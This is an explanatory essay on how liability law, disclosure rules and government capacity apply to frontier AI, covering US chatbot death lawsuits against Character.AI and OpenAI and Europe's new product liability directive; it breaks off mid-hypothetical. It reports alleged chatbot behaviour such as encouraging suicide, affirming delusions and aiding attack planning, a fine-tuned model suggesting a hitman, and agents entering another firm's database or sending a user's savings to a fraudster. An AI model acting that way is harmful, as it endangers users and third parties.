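# Is the law ready for advanced AI? Liability, disclosure, government capacity and barriers to useful deployment

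## How law deals with a dangerous and useful technology

Both general law and AI-specific law govern advanced AI. General law, which covers accidents, defective products, fraud, defamation and computer crime, applies to everybody and mostly predates the technology. The law that legislatures write specifically for AI is growing quickly. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

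Much of this activity concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the products that companies build on them. A developer trains the model and a deployer uses it in a product or service, though one company can do both. The same model might draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and find a security flaw in a bank's software, so a government trying to prevent the harm has to consider the benefits it would give up.

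### Before harm and after it

A government can act before anyone gets hurt, by requiring approval for a product, licensing the people who make or use it, setting technical standards, or obliging a company to disclose what it knows. Or it can wait, and leave courts and prosecutors to respond with damages, fines and criminal charges. The two approaches overlap a little, because the prospect of paying damages later gives a company a reason to be careful now. That incentive is most of the economic case for lawsuits. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, points out that insurance compensates victims far more cheaply. By several estimates, the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

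Regulating a technology before it causes harm requires someone in government who can predict that harm, and a poor prediction produces a rule that is too broad or irrelevant. Liability afterwards works only if the victim knows what happened and can prove that the defendant caused it, and if the defendant is within reach of a court and has enough money to pay for the harm. The threat of a lawsuit only partly deters a firm that could not pay, which lawyers call "judgment-proof." Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, reduced the choice to four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. In a model he published the following year, regulators know too little and lawsuits deter too little, so using both generally works better than relying on either alone.

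Whether the law should act early or wait also depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether it can be undone. No court can rerun an election that a fake video swung in its last days. When harm is slow and repairable, waiting lets a society learn what the problem is, but people get hurt in the meantime.

American federal policy on frontier models currently relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and criminal prosecution of misuse. The executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners receive them. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.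 Some states require more disclosure, though Congress can preempt, or override, state law.

### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Most accident law rests on negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they are liable even if they took reasonable care. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

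The best-known account of what counts as reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted against a tanker whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947) reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the injury (L). He held it fair to expect an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

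Suppose a developer is about to release a product with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, and $30,000 of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce expected harm by $50,000 (1/200 of $10 million). That is more than the testing costs, so a developer who skips it is negligent. If the testing cost $70,000, the developer could reasonably skip it.

Strict liability leads to the same decision about testing, since spending $30,000 saves $50,000 in expected damages. Shavell shows that in simple models negligence and strict liability produce the same level of care but different amounts of the risky activity. After the testing, $50,000 of expected harm remains, and under negligence the careful developer pays none of it. The developer will therefore go ahead with a release worth $60,000 to itself, even though the testing and remaining harm total $80,000. Strict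 liability would stop that release, because the developer would expect to pay the full $80,000.

If the release also brings $50,000 of benefit to people who never pay the developer, it is worth $110,000 in all, comfortably more than it costs, but strict liability still prevents it. This is one of the main reasons Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the basic rule for AI developers. Negligence is harder for courts to apply, because a judge has to establish what harm the defendant caused, as under strict liability, and also work out how careful the defendant was and how careful it should have been.

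Product law adds the idea of a defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a crack in one bottle out of thousands, and the seller is liable however careful it was. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The third kind is an inadequate instruction or warning. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a complaint about a chatbot's behaviour will usually allege a design defect, which requires the injured person to show something quite close to negligence.

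The law has not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Even if a chatbot did count as a product, product liability law would not cover some harms, such as those from a model that a company uses only internally or one that somebody steals.

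### What advanced AI changes

These rules have worked for many machines, but they are harder to apply to frontier models for a few specific reasons, the first being the range of things the models do. A lender's credit-scoring system has one job, so an auditor can test its predictions against known outcomes, and a second auditor can repeat the test. A frontier model has no single job to test. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), evaluators instead measure general abilities, using tasks that often look little like what people do with the models. The paper concludes that regulators should aim at particular uses. It argues that a rule aimed at the model itself would have to rely mostly on technical measures such as computing power, which are poor guides to harm.

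Hadfield (2026) disagrees in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, comparing AI to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that run on it. Whom the law should regulate probably depends on the harm. A rule about hiring tools can bind the employer who uses one. But if a criminal uses a model to help make a weapon, there is no law-abiding deployer to regulate, and the developer may be the last party that could have prevented the harm.

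Developers also cannot fully predict how their models will behave. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a person wrote, but the operations inside a frontier model come from an automated process of trial and error. In an example Hadfield gives, researchers further trained a model on samples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also began suggesting that people unhappy with their spouses hire a hitman. Such unpredictability complicates the law of negligence and design defects, which depends on what risks a company could have foreseen.

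AI can also advance faster than legislation. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. Many statutes take longer than those 16 months to pass and come into force.

Finally, some of these systems are agents, which make plans to reach a given goal and carry them out with little supervision. An agent is not a legal person, so a court has to find a human or a company behind it, and their existing duties may not cover what the agent did. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that malfunctions and repeatedly enters another firm's database. It damages nothing, but the firm spends heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. As he reads current accident law, the firm has no claim against the developer, however careless the developer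 was.

### Who knows, and who can act

Hand's test requires estimates of the probability of harm and the size of the loss. For a new frontier model, often only the developer can estimate either, and even its estimate may be rough. Outsiders cannot rebuild the largest AI models or repeat their training, whereas a regulator can buy a car and take it apart. Hadfield observes that governments know mostly what companies have chosen to tell them about these models. She proposes a confidential government register. Developers would have to report each frontier model's size, its training data, the tests they ran and the dangers they know of, and business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model.

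Lawsuits bring out some information, since a court can order a company to hand over documents. But they can also discourage a company from collecting information, because a developer that investigates a danger and finds one has created evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan regards this as a fault in any system of compensation, and an especially troubling one with AI, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

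Disclosure achieves little unless somebody can use the information. State capacity is a government's practical ability to understand, test and correct what it regulates, and it depends on staff, money, access, powers and independence. Staff must be able to read a developer's safety tests and notice what is missing, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Money pays for the staff and the computing they need. Access means being able to examine the model and the developer's internal results, preferably before release. Powers are the legal authority to demand information, order changes and punish refusal. Independence means being able to report bad news without fear of the company, or of a minister who wants the company to build a data centre locally.

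Technical expertise and legal powers can each be wasted without the other. Private testing organisations have expertise, but Ramakrishnan notes that they have access to the models only because the developers allow it, which gives them a strong reason not to offend the developers, and that former employees of those developers founded and staff many of them. An agency with legal powers but no technical staff would have the opposite problem. The chance of getting caught matters much more for deterrence than the size of the fine, so Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that spending on detection may do more good than heavier penalties.

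### Two kinds of mistake

The law can fail by allowing harmful products or by keeping useful ones off the market. Both mistakes hurt people, but those hurt by the first are easier to identify. Someone injured by a bad product may sue or talk to a newspaper, while someone whom a better product would have helped, had it reached the market two years earlier, usually does not know it. Officials can therefore expect much more public blame for an approval that goes wrong than for a delay, which gives them an incentive to be overly cautious.

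The second mistake is also hard to measure, because it requires a comparison with something that never happened. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that extra liability for using AI in hiring and lending may leave the decision with a human who is just as biased and much harder to audit. The warning is fair, but it doesn't establish that any particular AI system is better than the person it would replace. The first mistake can also go unnoticed. A harm spread thinly over a million people may never lead to a lawsuit, since none of them has lost enough to pay a lawyer.

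### Is general law enough?

One school of thought holds that most of the necessary law already exists. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends this view partly with the history of the elevator. Courts dealt with early elevator accidents largely by applying the ordinary duty of reasonable care, while legislatures passed special laws, such as a 1901 Minnesota statute that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson expects AI statutes to age as badly as those laws did, and to favour the large companies that can afford to help shape them.

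Lyons also gives modern examples. Defamation law can apply to ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, even though the wrong looked new, because the law has never required a human author. It is enough that someone published the falsehood and was at fault in doing so. He also praises a Utah law that stops businesses from escaping consumer-protection rules by blaming their AI.

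Dickinson concedes that the usual ways of finding fault work poorly when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can say why, but he replies that judges have met this sort of problem before. An old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, a federal court let the case go forward even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug with certainty.

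This works well for the many harms that have an identifiable victim, a solvent defendant and damage that money can largely repair, but less well for the rest. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence law is the right foundation, but he doubts that judges can fix two of its flaws. One is that it discourages developers from looking for danger. The other arises when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. A developer already facing ruin over one disaster might even take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive the judgment when it comes. He concludes that governments also need rules that apply before harm occurs and that give outsiders the power to check that developers are investigating the risks.

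So the dispute is largely about which harms can safely be left for courts to address after they occur, and whether governments are competent to deal with the rest. Ten cases, from lawsuits over chatbots to driverless cars, provide evidence on both points, and four questions apply to each. Did any rule cover what happened? Did the right information reach a body in a position to act on it? Did that body have the skill and legal power to do so? What useful things did the rule delay or prevent?

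## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Dozens of people have sued chatbot companies in American courts over suicides, killings and medical emergencies, without waiting for a statute about AI. Most of them claim negligence, product liability or wrongful death. A wrongful death claim lets relatives recover damages when somebody's wrongdoing kills a family member. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases. Nearly all the court decisions so far are preliminary rulings on whether a claim can go ahead.

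### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to them before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court that October. She alleged that he had withdrawn from his family and become attached to one character, and that the company had released a product it knew was dangerous for children. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), she claimed product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and a breach of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. She sued Character Technologies, which owns the app, along with its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders.

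The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether it would be a legal wrong. Conway therefore did not have to decide why Sewell Setzer died when she ruled on 21 May 2025.

She treated the app as a product for some purposes, so Garcia could bring product claims about its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot that declares its love for a user than to age checks, because the declaration is both a design choice and part of the conversation's content.

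Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, much as it protects a film or a video game, and that users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as expression. She left the question open, so saying that she found the chatbot to be a product and not speech overstates her ruling.

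Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, Conway also kept Google in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers, and kept the founders in because of their personal involvement in the product.

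In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used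 it to stop these conversations. If proven, these claims would help show that OpenAI could foresee the danger and had a safer design available.

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by evading its safeguards.

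By then more families had sued. On 3 February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the cases, so one judge handles the questions they share while each family keeps its own claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight, five of which concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also suspended all further argument about whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a coordinating judge took over.

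That judge, Ethan Schulman, now has 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There is no sign yet of a trial date or a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Some of these lawsuits concern the deaths of people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal suit over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to defer to the state case. He refused in April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything,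 according to Daily Journal (2026). The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

Two mass shootings have led to lawsuits over whether OpenAI should have warned someone. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the attack. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

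That argument looks weaker in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier but did not tell the police, and the shooter opened another. Altman later apologised to the town. Survivors and the provincial government are suing for negligence in California, whose Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. It is unclear whether any court will extend a similar duty to a company with hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with them.

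Other suits concern medical advice. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports that the parents of a 19-year-old student sued in May 2026 over his accidental overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and failed to warn him about lethal drug combinations. In July a Florida pastor claimed that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, which they call practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Legislatures, however, wrote the licensing laws with people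 in mind. None of the three suits seems to have produced a ruling yet.

State governments have also sued, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes Florida's 83-page complaint, which links ChatGPT to mass shootings and suicides and tries to make Altman personally liable, with possible penalties in the billions of dollars. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October.

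In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This avoids some obstacles that families face, because a state suing over deceptive claims does not usually have to prove that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. The complaints also cover poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints share long passages of text. Counting Florida, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, and none seems to have decided them yet.

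### What a claimant has to prove

OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict product liability claims, though they could still sue for negligence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, says some courts now ask whether the particular feature at issue resembles something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism, instead of whether software in general is a product. Conway took a similar approach in Garcia.

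In California, a family's lawsuit can get past the first stage without settling whether the chatbot is a product. McLaughlin (2023) tentatively ruled in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a case about the Uber app, that the claim could go forward on the allegation that the app was a product, and that the evidence could wait until later. McLaughlin also noted that a trial court's written decisions do not bind anyone else. Congress could settle the question nationally, and one bill, the AI LEAD Act, would declare AI systems to be products.

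Claimants must next show that the product's design was defective. The American Law Institute's test requires a reasonable alternative design, but California law is more favorable to claimants. They can argue that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, which is one of the Raines' arguments according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

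In their petition for coordination, the families blame ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human-like manner, tendency to agree with the user, constant prompts to continue, and availability at any hour. Memory and constant availability would be easier to defend because they are useful to many people, whereas it is difficult to see who benefits when a chatbot agrees with a delusion. Ending a conversation at the first mention of suicide might be even more harmful, because it could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A jury would have to compare specific alternatives, such as passing the conversation to a trained person, and estimate how often each would help.

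Causation is probably the hardest element to prove in the suicide cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between someone else's earlier negligence and the death. They make exceptions, such as when a hospital had the person in its care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to hold pastors liable for failing to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly out of concern that such a duty would discourage people from seeking help. The families suing OpenAI say their cases are different because ChatGPT actively encouraged suicide.

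Even so, they must show that the encouragement was a substantial factor in the death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those people would die whatever ChatGPT wrote, and it may well have dissuaded others. These statistics cannot decide an individual case, so much depends on the person's history. OpenAI stresses that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Courts in these cases at least have a written record of the conversations, which they usually lack when trying to reconstruct someone's last months.

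Four of the first eight families rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. They cite California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A chatbot cannot commit a crime, and the families may struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI deliberately encouraged a suicide when no employee had read the person's conversations.

OpenAI may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of it, people generally cannot sue Facebook over what another user posts. A chatbot composes its own replies, so the company that runs it looks more like an author than a host. The company could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts, but a newspaper columnist does much the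 same and is still an author. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia, so that case is not an example, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on the point.

The First Amendment is a more serious defence. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, partly because the Constitution protected the songs. Osbourne was singing to the public and knew nothing about that listener, whereas a chatbot replies to one person who may have just described what he is planning. This difference helps the families, but judges would still have to decide which replies are protected, since a sympathetic conversation about a bleak philosopher is also a reply to one person. The Florida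 State University litigation could produce an answer sooner than the San Francisco cases. OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence in the Florida litigation, and the widow replied in October that free speech does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Terms of service are a weaker defense. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid them to bypass safety measures. But minors can generally cancel their contracts, and Suzanne Adams never agreed to the terms. Courts are inconsistent even when the user is an adult. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman says in KQED's coverage of a suit against xAI that whether terms bind a user often depends on how the screen looked when the user accepted them.

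### What the companies changed

Both companies announced new protections soon after they were first sued. When Garcia sued, Character.AI publicised a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. It later built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT handles distress and admitted that safeguards could weaken during long conversations. Within five weeks it had introduced parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT and receive an alert about signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and restrict accounts that seemed to belong to minors.

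The suits very likely played some part in this, but companies were also under pressure from regulators and lawmakers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions, and in October California passed a law that requires operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its ban on teenagers' open-ended chats. The suits added to that pressure too, because Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified to the Senate that September, so the effects of the suits and the regulators can't be neatly separated.

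There is also little public evidence about how well the changes work. Mathias Habib died nearly seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. Those controls depend on a parent suspecting danger, and his father told reporters that the family thought ChatGPT was safe, so they had not been worried.

### Lawsuits as a form of regulation

Lawsuits can force a company to reveal things that no statute requires it to publish. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep them secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked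 for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applied. She set the release for 8 December but held back the conversations about weapons and explosives. Reporters had already obtained some of the material, which limits what the order adds, but the public will no longer have to rely on leaks.

Internal documents matter more than transcripts for proving negligence, because they can show what a company knew and which precautions it rejected. Chambers notes that a defendant may have to hand over records of its design decisions, testing and risk assessments even if it wins on the law. Europe's new product liability rules also give claimants a way to obtain evidence. This evidence may not reach the public, though, because courts often let companies share documents confidentially and a settlement can end a case before the documents are used at trial. Lawsuits also bring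 out records only after somebody has been hurt and has sued, whereas a regulator with the legal power to demand records can do so before anyone is harmed.

The process is also slow. Garcia's case lasted about 15 months and ended without a trial. The Raines have waited just as long, and OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model their son used, from ChatGPT. A settlement with one family leaves the next to argue the same points from the beginning. Settlements with governments can accomplish more. Stan draws a comparison with the tobacco industry, which paid the states hundreds of billions of dollars and had to change how it marketed cigarettes, without a Supreme Court ruling that cigarettes were defective. The state suits against OpenAI could end similarly, with a small group of attorneys general and company lawyers writing rules for a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

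Those rules could easily be too cautious about health. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of them came to serious harm by following the advice, more than 40 people a day would have a possible lawsuit. Someone who recognised the signs of a stroke because of ChatGPT would have no reason to sue. OpenAI would bear the cost of the injuries but receive very little of the benefit, so refusing to discuss medicine might seem sensible.

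Negligence law does not require that, because it requires only precautions whose benefits justify their burdens. A company could have its chatbot decline to write a schedule for stopping anti-seizure medicine and tell the user to call the prescribing doctor, but still explain what the medicine does. So far there is little sign that lawsuits have made developers avoid the subject. In January 2026, while the Raine case and several others were pending, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for health questions.

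## Europe's new product liability rules and the AI liability law it dropped

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed two liability laws that would cover AI. An injured person usually cannot see inside the system that caused the harm, but the company being sued can. Both proposals addressed this problem, which the families suing OpenAI also face. One proposal, a revision of the Product Liability Directive, holds manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It became law in 2024 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that someone had been careless with an AI system, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

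### Software as a product

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail in Europe. *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) defines products to include software, and this covers AI systems whether they run on the user's device or on the company's servers.

The developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does any business that sells the system under its own name. Suppose a German pharmacy chain puts its brand on a health assistant that runs on an American developer's model. The model is a component of the assistant, so if a defect in the model injures a customer, she can claim the whole loss from either company and leave them to divide it between themselves. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. A business that substantially modifies another company's product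 becomes a manufacturer too, which may include companies that retrain a model for a new purpose. None of these businesses can use its terms of service to limit its liability to the injured customer.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free program into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects. The exemption is harder to apply to AI developers that let anyone download their models. A product can be commercial even if it is free, and a developer may give a model away to attract customers to its paid services. Courts will have to decide whether giving away a model for that reason is a commercial activity.

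### Defects that appear after release

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to California's consumer-expectations test, and the injured person does not have to propose a better design. Courts must consider how people, including children, will foreseeably use the product. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product acceptable by listing every conceivable side effect.

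The EU's 1985 product liability rules let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That is reasonable for a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls once it is sold. The new directive keeps this defence, except for defects caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update while these remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has control until it shuts the chatbot down.

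A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour, such as a system that continues to learn, also remains liable if that behaviour hurts someone. If an update or further learning changes a product substantially, the result counts as a new product from that moment. AI systems on sale before 9 December 2026 should therefore come under the new rules after their next substantial change.

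Another defence could be more valuable to AI developers. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Developers might claim this about much of their models' strange behaviour. But the company's own ignorance is no excuse, and the relevant period includes any time it still controls the product. Once researchers have published evidence that a model's safeguards fail in long conversations, its developer could hardly call that defect undiscoverable. Countries may also restrict the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national legislation, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

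### Proving a defect

The injured person does not have to show carelessness, but she must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in two ways.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court has to keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the company may have to compile new documents and present technical material in a form she can understand. In much of Europe, litigants have had far less access to each other's documents than in America. Reed Smith warns companies that the files they may have to hand over could include messages to their in-house lawyers, which many EU countries do not treat as privileged.

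If a company withholds the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

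The most useful presumption in AI cases will probably be the one for technically complex products. If a claimant has seen the company's evidence and still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, she need only show that the one she cannot prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof difficult. The company can rebut this presumption, like the others.

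How much the presumption helps claimants depends on the country. National law often demands a high degree of probability, so having to show only that something is "likely" makes a claimant's task meaningfully easier. The presumption may change little in Ireland, where a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more likely than not. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would let claimants use the presumption more easily. Courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed, because the directive generally forbids countries to be either stricter or more lenient than the common rules.

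### Late national laws

All 27 member states must write the new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but many will miss the deadline. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, as Hesse (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had still not put a bill before parliament in early December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

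The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. An Austrian injured by a faulty app in January may have to rely on the old rules, under which it is less clear that an app is a product. Judges should interpret those rules in line with the directive where they can, and she might be able to sue the Austrian state for being late, but neither is an easy substitute for a claim under the new rules.

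The EU also had to correct a gap in the directive's dates. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply only to those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

### The proposal for careless conduct

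The Product Liability Directive mainly covers manufacturers. A hospital that ignores the instructions for its software has not made a defective product, so an injured patient would have to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have covered such negligence claims, against users of AI as well as developers. It would have kept each country's definition of negligence and changed only how a victim could prove her case.

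Under its disclosure rule, a court could order a company to hand over evidence about an AI system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, a category for sensitive uses such as hiring. A victim could request the order before suing if the company had already refused to give her the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

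The proposal's presumption of causation covered only the link between the defendant's carelessness and what the AI system did. Suppose a warehouse operator ignores an instruction to keep its robots away from areas where people work, and a robot runs into an employee. She would have to prove that the operator was careless and that the robot injured her. If it was reasonably likely that the carelessness had influenced what the robot did, the court would presume that it had. For systems outside the high-risk category, she would also have to persuade the court that this influence was excessively difficult to prove.

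### One faulty agent under both laws

Suppose in 2027 a woman named Anna subscribes to an AI agent that manages her medicines and household money. After an update, the agent sets her automatic pill dispenser to ten times the correct dose of a blood-pressure drug. She faints, breaks her hip and loses €4,000 in wages. That same week, the agent also deletes her family photographs and sends €20,000 of her savings to a fraudster posing as her bank.

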